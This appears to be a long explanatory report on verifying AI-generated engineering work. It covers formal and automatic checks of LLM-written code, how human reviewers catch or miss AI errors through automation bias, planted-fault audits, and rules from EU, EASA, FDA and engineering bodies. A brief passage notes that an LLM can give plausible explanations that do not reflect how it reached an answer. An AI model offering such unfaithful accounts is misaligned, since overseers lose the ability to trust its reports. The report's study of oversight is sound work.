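Code can be checked automatically in more ways than calculations, simulations or geometry. Tests run it on selected inputs, static analysis looks for known kinds of mistake, and a mathematical proof shows that it meets a formal specification for every permitted input. *Generating Automotive Code* describes a typical order, in which generated code must pass structure, compilation and style checks before integration testing.

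Early results showed why such checks are necessary. *ESBMC* describes a study of 112,000 C programs written by seven older LLMs. The tool proved that most of the programs had at least one safety violation.

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports an experiment on software for Scania trucks that shows the steps in an industrial setting. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much older GPT-4o written requirements and files describing the surrounding software, and asked them to write two safety-critical modules. One keeps the gearbox from engaging when the engine could overspeed, and the other warns the driver when the power-steering fluid is low.

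Four conventional programs then checked the code. A compiler confirmed that it would build, and a proof tool called Frama-C compared it with a formal specification. A third program looked for violations of MISRA-C, a set of rules for writing C safely. The fourth, which the researchers had built, checked that the module called only permitted functions and in the right order. The table shows the results for the engineers' own code and for the six AI attempts that the paper presents:

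| | Compiles | Proof | MISRA-C | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox: engineers | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gearbox: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2 attempts) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gearbox: GPT-4o | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Steering fluid: engineers | Pass | Pass | Fail (shared files only) | Pass |
| Steering fluid: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2 attempts) | Pass | No proof in 10 minutes | Fail | Pass |
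| Steering fluid: GPT-4o | Pass | No proof in 10 minutes | Fail | Pass |

Claude's gearbox code did better than the engineers' code on these checks, although the researchers think the engineers' MISRA-C failures reflect Scania's own version of the rules. None of the AI code for the steering-fluid module was proved correct. It may still have been correct, but the process rejects unproven code, which is the safe choice. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and don't report that any of the AI's code went into a truck.

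LLMs can often produce code along with a proof that it meets its specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used 12,504 formal specifications in three programming languages. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These languages are designed for proofs, so the results may not apply to the C code in a truck. The failures are relatively harmless because the proof checker rejects them.

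A proof covers only the properties and inputs in the specification. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes control rules written by an LLM and checked against 11 requirements. A solver proved three safety properties for every valid input, including that the controller never overshoots its target. Random tests covered the remaining requirements. The proof would not apply if a broken sensor sent a value outside the valid range. According to the paper, the verification tools themselves also need testing.

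Conventional static analysis can't check whether code does what its author intended. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes using an LLM to do this for vehicle cybersecurity software. The LLM first clarifies the written requirements, then compares the code with them. This method could cover more than half of the requirements that engineers previously had to check by running the software, but that figure doesn't measure how often the LLM's judgments are correct. The paper presents the method as an addition to testing. The method is a weaker check than a proof, especially if a similar LLM wrote the code.

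### When checking takes longer than the work

A common objection is that an engineer could do the job in the time it takes to check the AI. Let h be the hours an engineer needs to do the job by hand, p the chance that the AI's version passes, and c the extra hours people spend on prompting and checking. If the engineer has to start again whenever the AI fails, using AI saves time on average only when:

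c < p × h

GPT-5.5 eventually met every requirement in 9 of Son and colleagues' 50 briefs, a success rate (p) of 18%. If an engineer needs 20 hours for a brief like these, using AI saves time on average only if it adds less than 3.6 hours of human work per brief. That work includes turning each brief into limits that the load analysis can test. The model's own time, an average of 68 minutes per brief, matters less because the engineer can do something else meanwhile.

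The Scania experiment measured how long checking takes. The LLMs took 2 to 11 minutes to write a module, and the four checks took less than 90 seconds of computing time on the engineers' versions. Writing the formal specification and proving that the engineers' code met it took about two working weeks per module. The steering-fluid module has only 88 lines of code, which an engineer might write in two days.

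An LLM could save Scania up to 2 days out of 12 if the company would have proved the code anyway, but if it introduced the proof only because an LLM had written the code, it would spend 10 days to save 2. The extra work per version falls if the company reuses the specification, since it can check every later version of the module against it.

Long waits can also be a drawback. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 42 minutes to design a simple part from text and 98 minutes for a complex one, and its longest run in the tests took 3 hours 41 minutes. Zou and colleagues consider this too slow for the quick changes that design work requires.

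The objection is therefore strong for small, critical pieces of work that each need a new specification, but weak for screening, where 20 hours of full simulation replace 10,000.

### When the requirement is wrong

Suppose an LLM drafts a requirement that the brake-pedal bracket withstand 800 newtons, but a frightened driver can press with 2,000. The surrogate model, the full simulation and the CAD checks all use 800, and so does the physical test, because the rig's operator takes the load from the same document. The bracket passes every check, and more accurate checks wouldn't catch the error because they would still use the wrong load.

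Automatically written tests don't solve this. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (2026) describes software checks generated from the text request for a part, and more detailed requests led to more checks. A requirement that nobody wrote down produces no check, so GPT-6 Astra's loose drive components could get full marks. Göpfert and colleagues note that some unwritten requirements are hard to put into words.

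At Scania, the written requirements for the steering-fluid module were so poor that the researchers struggled to turn them into a formal specification. They also left out company conventions, such as how to interpret the status of a stored value. The researchers filled the gaps by studying the engineers' existing code, but an LLM writing a new module might have no such code to consult. A specification based on existing code can also copy that code's mistakes, and code with those mistakes will then pass formal verification.

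The best protection is to check the requirement against information that doesn't depend on it. A second engineer can work out the load on the bracket without seeing the LLM's figure, so that a large difference between the two reveals a problem before anyone draws the part. The company can also fit force sensors to the pedals of existing cars and measure how hard drivers press in an emergency stop.

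## Where human checks are placed and how many errors they catch

Human checks catch very different numbers of errors depending on how they are arranged, even with the same AI and the same engineer. Having a second engineer calculate the load on a bracket without seeing the AI's figure is a strong check, but an expensive one. It is cheaper for an engineer to read and approve the AI's output, or to look only at what the AI has flagged.

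### Five places for a human check

Suppose an AI checks 10,000 stress calculations, 1,000 of which contain a fault. It misses 2% of the faults, which is 20, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,000 sound calculations. An engineer who checks the calculations with an open mind overlooks 20% of the faults that the AI missed. An engineer who relaxes because the AI has already approved a calculation overlooks 60% of them. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that nobody dismisses a correct flag.

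| Who checks what | Calculations to check | Faults left | Share of all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer, flagged calculations only | 1,430 | 20 | 2% |
| One engineer, flagged calculations and a random tenth of the rest | 2,287 | 18.4 | 1.8% |
| One engineer, every calculation, swayed by the AI's approval | 10,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| One engineer, every calculation, judging before seeing the AI's answer | 10,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
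| Two engineers, every calculation, each working alone | 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.08% |

A reviewer who checks only the flagged calculations catches none of the faults the AI missed, as in the hybrid weld strategy. The reviewer can also let more faults through by dismissing correct flags, as the re-inspectors did in the million-part example. Dismissing 2% of the 980 correct flags here would double the number of faults that get through. Reviewing only flagged calculations suits cosmetic defects and faults that a later test will catch.

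Random sampling of accepted outputs finds few misses, as on the production line, but it can show that the AI has become less reliable. If a software update made the AI miss 20% of faults instead of 2%, a random tenth of the accepted calculations would contain about 20 faults instead of 2, and the engineers would soon notice. Sampling is worthwhile at any level of stakes, but it shouldn't be the only protection against a fault that could hurt someone.

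An engineer who reviews every calculation can catch errors in the ones that weren't flagged. At five minutes each, reviewing 10,000 calculations takes about 830 hours, compared with about 120 hours for the flagged ones alone. Full review makes sense when the possible faults are serious enough to justify the time. Even then, if the AI used the wrong plate thickness, the engineer won't notice without opening the drawing.

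If engineers work out their own answer before seeing the AI's, the check takes longer still, because they have to do the calculation instead of reading it. At half an hour each, the 10,000 calculations would take 5,000 hours. This check makes more sense for a few high-stakes decisions, such as the ASIL of a braking hazard. If the engineer's answer differs from the AI's, at least one is wrong, but matching answers can share a mistake.

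A second engineer who works independently can catch errors the first overlooks. This is the most expensive kind of check and suits high-stakes judgements that no test can check. It still fails if both engineers start from the same wrong requirement.

### Why the error rates may not multiply

The 0.4% in the table is 2% multiplied by 20%. The general rule is:

share of faults left = share the AI misses × share of those misses that the person overlooks

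The second number, the share of faults that reviewers overlook, has to be measured on faults that the AI missed. A firm is more likely to know the share for all faults. Using that figure instead assumes that reviewers' errors are independent of the AI's, which is unlikely if the same faults are hard for both, as faint defects were for the two weld models.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 faults are hard to find, for people and AI alike:

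| | Easy faults (900) | Hard faults (100) | All faults (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misses | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Engineer overlooks | 135 (15%) | 65 (65%) | 200 (20%) |
| Both miss | 0.3 | 11.7 | 12 |

Twelve faults remain, or 1.2%, rather than the 4 expected from multiplying by the engineer's overall miss rate of 20%. The same number remain when the AI's approval sways the engineer, but this engineer never saw the AI's answer, so having the engineer judge first wouldn't help. A different kind of test might, such as ultrasound for a crack too faint to see in a photograph.

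In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI help, at least four weeks apart. In 93 instances, a pathologist with AI help gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. Without the AI, the pathologist had been right in 12 of these and wrong in the other 81, though the unaided diagnosis may have been a different mistake. The figures suggest that difficult cases caused more of the shared errors than the AI's influence did.

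When a person and an AI judge the same blurry image, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests, and people may not allow for this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its reading as independent of their own.

People and AI can also have different weaknesses, which makes them more useful together. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) found that generative AI overlooked many software usability problems that human inspectors found, and raised more false alarms. It recommends using AI to support inspectors rather than replace them.

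A second AI is a cheaper reviewer than a second engineer, but its agreement with the first AI can mislead people. In a quiz experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that had the right answer abandoned it for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. The rate rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

AI reviewers also do much better on some faults than on others. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with one planted bug in each function. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. Detection of bugs that required specialist knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. For one function, all five reviews raised a concern other than the planted bug and declared the faulty code correct.

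### Factory workers and an AI inspector

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Forty-eight workers had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that highlighted the suspicious parts of the image.

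| | Defects found | Correct AI verdicts followed | Wrong AI verdicts overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.9% | | |
| Workers with the score | 82.0% | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 93.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Workers who saw only the score found fewer defects than the AI would have found alone, because they overruled some of its correct flags. The AI flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards, and these workers released at least three of those 26 on average. Workers with the heatmap, which showed what had triggered each flag, overruled correct flags less often.

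The experiment shows much less about whether workers catch defects the AI misses. Going by the published accuracy figures, the AI was wrong about only five boards, and only two of those were defective boards it had passed. The experiment also had no group of workers without AI, so the results can't show whether the AI improved on unaided inspection.

A second experiment, with 113 radiologists and 50 chest X-rays, was less encouraging. Radiologists who saw a heatmap overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 57.7% for those who didn't. The difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that heatmaps help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

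### What wrong advice does to a reviewer

In other experiments, automation bias was severe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

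When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The very experienced radiologists' error rate therefore rose from about 18% to 55%, close to the rise from 20% to 60% in the stress-calculation example. However, the AI was simulated and its errors were frequent, so these figures may not apply to a real product.

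The effort needed to reject an AI output also affects how many errors people catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A firm creates the same problem if an engineer can approve a calculation with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it.

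Experts doing their usual work may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that didn't find it. However, the radiologists in Dratsch's study showed the bias despite their expertise.

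Results from software are mixed too. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers found defects more accurately with AI help, but less accurately when the AI described or classified a defect wrongly. Giving testers detailed background knowledge reduced some of the harm.

AI comments can also draw attention away from serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received code reviews written by an LLM. The developers found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

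### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

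Much depended on which was better. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The researchers cite one study that found both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

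People who are good at a task may also be good at recognising when to trust the AI. If so, a firm should choose reviewers who can do the work well themselves.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 420 papers on generative AI. People and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, they again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35).

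Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding is exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

Neither analysis shows that safety reviews are useless. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision and could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A firm can restrict that power by letting the reviewer reject anything the AI has passed, but requiring a further test before the reviewer releases anything the AI has flagged. The reviewer can then only reduce the number of faults that get through, though there will be more false alarms.

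### Rare faults, tired reviewers and lost skills

A better AI makes the reviewer's job more monotonous. In the stress-calculation example, about 1 in 430 of the calculations the AI approves is faulty. An engineer who spends five minutes on each would read for about 36 hours, on average, to come across a faulty one.

See and colleagues warn that automation can turn active inspection into passive supervision, which makes lapses of attention worse. They cite a recommended limit of two hours of continuous visual inspection. They also note that too much time leads to false alarms. The right limits for reading calculations or code may differ.

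Reviewers may also have good reason to check less as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a person should spend checking AI output. Suppose every five minutes of checking finds half of the remaining errors. An engineer weighs the value of another minute against its cost, and stops when 1% of the outputs would still be wrong:

| AI's error rate | Checking time per output | Errors left |
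|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15 minutes | 1% |
| 4% | 10 minutes | 1% |
| 2% | 5 minutes | 1% |

The better AI saves time but doesn't make the finished work more reliable, because the value of another minute of checking depends on how many errors remain, not on how many there were at the start. The final error rate can change if checking finds errors at a different pace. To make products safer as well as finish them sooner, the firm has to set a stricter target for the errors left after review.

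An engineer who believes the AI's error rate is 2% when it is 8% will stop reviewing after five minutes and leave 4% of outputs wrong. That engineer will also look the most productive, so a firm that rewards time saved may reward overconfidence. Longer reviews don't necessarily mean that engineers were more careful, either. According to *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), review time and the number of revisions are poor measures of the effort it takes to judge AI-written code.

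Engineers who only approve calculations may lose the skill to do them, because they get little practice. The experiments above are too short to measure this loss. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written code affects reviewers' skills, fatigue and automation bias, especially among junior and mid-level staff. In the meantime, a firm could have reviewers do some jobs without AI, which would keep them in practice and provide answers to compare with the AI's.

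### Judging first

Judging before seeing the AI's answer can protect a reviewer from the AI's errors, but the protection may not last. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 members of the public to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. The supposed AI was wrong about one of the three cases.

In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But after the people who had judged first saw the AI's answer and could change their minds, only 43.2% of them were right. Among people who saw the AI's answer at the start, 34.2% were right when they confirmed or changed it. The difference between 43.2% and 34.2% was not statistically significant.

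People who judged alone also missed out on the AI's help. When the AI was right, 35.1% of them judged both cases correctly, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen its answer. A firm could keep the benefits of both independent judgement and the AI's help by recording the engineer's judgement first and sending any disagreement with the AI to a third person.

Experts who make a correct judgement before seeing an AI's answer can still abandon it afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the share was above 25%. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

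A person can also do the work first and have the AI check it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI help for people who score sleep recordings. The help worked particularly well as a quality-control step when the AI also explained its results. Used this way, a person and the AI together often beat the AI alone on clinically important totals, but usually not at identifying individual events.

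### Planting faults to measure the catch rate

A firm can find out how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known faults in the work they review, as Sandia did with the foil tabs. It should plant some in outputs that the AI has approved, because only those show whether the AI's approval makes reviewers careless. If the planted faults are easier to spot than the ones the AI misses, the measured catch rate will be too high.

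A test of a reviewer should record false rejections and the reasons given, as well as the defects caught. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which 65 defects and 69 harmless changes were planted in scientific software. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the defects. The reviewer rejected 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, but also 40 of the harmless changes. It gave the right reason for rejecting 44 of the 46 defects. If a reviewer rejects a faulty drawing for the wrong reason, someone may fix the wrong thing, and the reviewer may then approve the drawing with the original fault still in it.

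Small tests leave a reviewer's catch rate very uncertain. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an audit found 10 of 12 planted defects, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 95% for the catch rate. This rules out a reviewer who misses 60% of defects, but not one who misses 40%. If a reviewer caught 80 of 100 defects, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%.

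The reviewers also must not have access to the answers. *CrossAudit* (2026) planted 43 defects but accidentally exposed the answer key, so it could no longer claim that the test was blind.

### Confidence scores, labels and authority

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show reviewers the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of either, but in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone.

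In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions, so its low confidence picked out questions that needed a person. Confidence scores may be more useful for choosing what to review than for helping the reviewer.

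Telling reviewers that AI did the work may make them more careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study of 28 developers, who searched more and repaired code better when they knew a machine had written it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI label did not bias reviewers' ratings of code, but the author's job title did. Hiding the author's rank may therefore reduce bias.

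None of these experiments tested whether it helps to let a reviewer stop a release, but arithmetic supports the idea. In the stress-calculation example, an engineer who judges first catches 16 of the AI's 20 misses. If a manager overrides a quarter of those 16 objections to meet a deadline, the number of faults that get through doubles from 4 to 8.

### Whether an approver is a real safeguard

In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It stopped so often, and its error messages were so poorly explained, that operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed. Software flaws caused six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. In one case,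 the operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses.

The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 76 of 87 studies reported better results for people with AI than for people alone. AI for detecting bleeding in the brain worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. Other studies found that frequent false alarms added to reviewers' work. These comparisons with people alone show that AI helps people, but they don't show whether people catch the AI's mistakes.

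Dickerson's criticism is convincing when applied to approvers who see little more than the machine's message, like the Therac-25 operators. It applies much less to a radiologist who examines the scan, or to an engineer who calculates the load independently. A firm can tell which kind of reviewer it has by giving the reviewer designs with planted faults that the AI has already approved. If the reviewer approves nearly all of them too, the review adds little protection against the AI's errors.

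The table below matches validation layers to tasks. It combines the arithmetic and experiments above rather than following a standard, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

| Harm from a missed fault | A test or measurement can check the output | Only human judgement can check the output |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a scratch or a misplaced bug report | Automatic check, with an occasional random sample | Review of flagged items and a random sample of the rest |
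| Moderate, such as scrapped parts or months of delay | Automatic check of every output, with human review of failures and a random sample of passes | One person reviews every output, with limited hours and planted faults to measure the catch rate |
| High, such as injury or death | Automatic check that doesn't share the AI's weaknesses, plus an engineer who independently confirms the loads, limits or rules it uses | Two engineers judge separately before seeing the AI's answer, a third settles disagreements, and any of them can stop the release |

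## What regulators and professional bodies require

Firms are not always free to decide how much AI error to accept. Some regulators bar certain models from certain jobs, and others specify who must check the output or how well the AI must perform. Few set a permitted error rate. Most of the rules are written for AI inside a product and contain little about the AI an engineer uses to design one.

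### Medicines: the EU's draft Annex 22

The clearest prohibition is in Annex 22, a draft addition to the European Union's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines for medicine factories. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, published the draft in July 2025.

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static (they don't keep learning during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Factories may use them for other work if adequately qualified and trained people take responsibility for the output. These people don't have to be the Qualified Person, the named person who certifies each batch of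 medicine under EU law.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. The inspectors' group drafting the annex, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs, aims to send the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026).

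The final text may not contain the prohibition. Many respondents wanted factories to be able to use generative AI. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in June and July 2026 on the safeguards that such use would need. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, told O'Connell in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters must decide whether to judge a model by its impact on patients and products instead of by whether it is deterministic.

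The draft requires any model it allows to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory needs to know how well that process performs. Suppose human inspectors find 80% of cracked vials, and a model finds 85 out of 100 in a test. With 95% confidence, the model's true detection rate could be as low as about 78%, which is below the inspectors' rate. If the model found 850 out of 1,000, the lower limit would be about 83%, and the factory could claim that the model was at least as good as the inspectors.

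The draft also addresses several of the testing problems described earlier. It would require factories to verify the labels on test data, include every subgroup, such as each type of defect, and keep the data away from the people who train the model. It would allow them to set different acceptance criteria for different subgroups.

A factory can test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. But it must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process, and may need to have every output reviewed. Bhandari considers this the harder option because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a reviewer is consistent.

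### Aircraft: EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. A system that helps a pilot compare airports for a diversion would be Level 1 if the pilot makes the decision.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, they cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also added Level 3 to its concept paper, which is guidance, not regulation.

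EASA's proposed AI framework responds to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act, and the agency expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The framework would still allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*.

These rules are mainly about AI used in aviation operations. Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI tools for engineers separately, as "trustworthy AI tools". The related industry standard (SAE International's ARP6983, EUROCAE's ED-324) is also about products that contain AI. The tool qualification rules in DO-178C and DO-330 are still the relevant ones for an LLM that writes test cases for flight software.

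An organisation that designs aircraft under EASA's rules must have someone independent check the evidence that a design complies. This requirement applies to a stress calculation whether an engineer or an LLM wrote it.

### Machinery and other products

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without giving a figure, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions.

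The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and toys, according to Prompt Media's *UE vrea să simplifice normele privind IA* (2026). The Council gave final approval in June, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

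They also aim to prevent the AI Act from duplicating the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Under that regulation, an independent body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. If a factory robot uses such a system to stop when someone comes too close, its maker needs an outside assessment of that function. Using an LLM to design the bracket that holds the robot's safety guard does not trigger an assessment, even though the guard could fall off if the bracket broke. The maker is still responsible for assessing the machine's risks and making it safe.

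In the UK, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires anyone who designs or makes equipment for use at work to ensure that it is safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty applies whatever design method they use, so a firm that relied on a faulty AI stress calculation would have to show that it took reasonable precautions. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act in most workplaces, can therefore question the design of a pressure vessel without an AI-specific rule.

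The table shows how far each set of rules applies to AI in the product and to AI that people use to design or make it:

| Rules | AI in the product | AI used to design or make the product | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | No | Yes, in medicine manufacturing | Draft; final text due at the end of 2026 |
| EASA's AI proposal | Yes | Separate work on AI tools | First proposal awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 |
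| AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, for certain safety components | Not usually | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, for certain safety functions | Only through the maker's general duties | Applies from January 2027 |
| Health and Safety at Work Act | Yes, in equipment for work | Yes, through the designer's general duty | In force |

### The FDA's rule on AI-written documents

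The FDA sent a drug manufacturer a warning letter in April 2026 over documents written by AI, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). The company had allegedly told inspectors that it used AI to create product specifications, procedures and production records.

The FDA cited the company for failing to review the documents, not for using AI. According to the letter, an authorised member of the company's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This review requirement is fixed, but companies are free to choose their tools.

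The rule doesn't specify how thorough the review has to be. National Law Review argues that companies would have more reason to innovate if they could gradually reduce their review of a tool's output as evidence of its reliability grew. Without clear guidance, quality staff have little incentive to review less, because the FDA could hold them responsible for whatever they missed.

### Signing AI-assisted work

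In the United States, a licensed professional engineer who seals a drawing takes personal responsibility for it. Engineers may seal a drawing only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work, which the model law that guides state licensing boards defines as direct control and personal supervision.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that an engineer who reviews documents after someone else has prepared them, without taking part in the design, has not been in responsible charge. By this standard, carefully checking a finished AI-generated design may not be enough. The engineer would also have to make the important decisions along the way, such as which loads a bridge bracket must carry and which concept to develop. The researcher in Tan's wing-spar study came closer to this by approving the acceptance criteria as well as judging the results.

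In Case 24-02, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered an engineer who had used AI software to produce design documents and reviewed them only at a high level. The client then found incorrect dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that using the software was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge. It also found no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

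The board's opinions are advisory, but state licensing boards can take away an engineer's licence. They already discipline engineers for "plan stamping", which means sealing work they did not supervise. They could treat sealing unsupervised AI output the same way without writing a new rule.

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) similarly states in its policy on AI and engineering responsibility that AI cannot be accountable for a design and cannot replace a professional engineer's training, experience and judgement.

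Most engineers in the UK don't need a licence, but the law restricts some work. For example, only engineers on a government-appointed panel may take charge of designing a large reservoir. Chartered engineers must follow their institution's code of conduct. The Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering publish shared ethical principles, under which engineers should work accurately and rigorously, and only in areas where they are competent. An engineer who couldn't have done a stress calculation unaided would therefore struggle to justify signing the AI's version.

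Much of safety-critical manufacturing falls outside this system of personal sign-off. Most US states don't require a license for engineers who design products for their employer, so the person who approves a brake-pedal bracket for production may have no license to lose. The company is accountable instead, through product safety law and the courts.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a faulty bracket has to prove that it was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that an LLM chose the wall thickness or that an engineer reviewed that choice thoroughly. This gives the manufacturer a financial reason to catch such errors, but the directive doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

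### The case for a fixed prohibition

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" AI systems unsuitable in aviation where people can't understand or track how the systems reach a decision. The association also rejects the idea that calling a system AI justifies a lower level of control.

Generative AI poses similar problems in medicine factories. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that an LLM can't easily meet several of the draft annex's requirements:

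- A factory can't show that its test cases were absent from the LLM's training data if it has no access to that data.
- An LLM can give a plausible explanation of its answer that doesn't reflect how it produced the answer.
- The probability an LLM assigns to its words doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so it is a poor basis for marking an answer as undecided.
- The supplier may change the LLM without the factory noticing.

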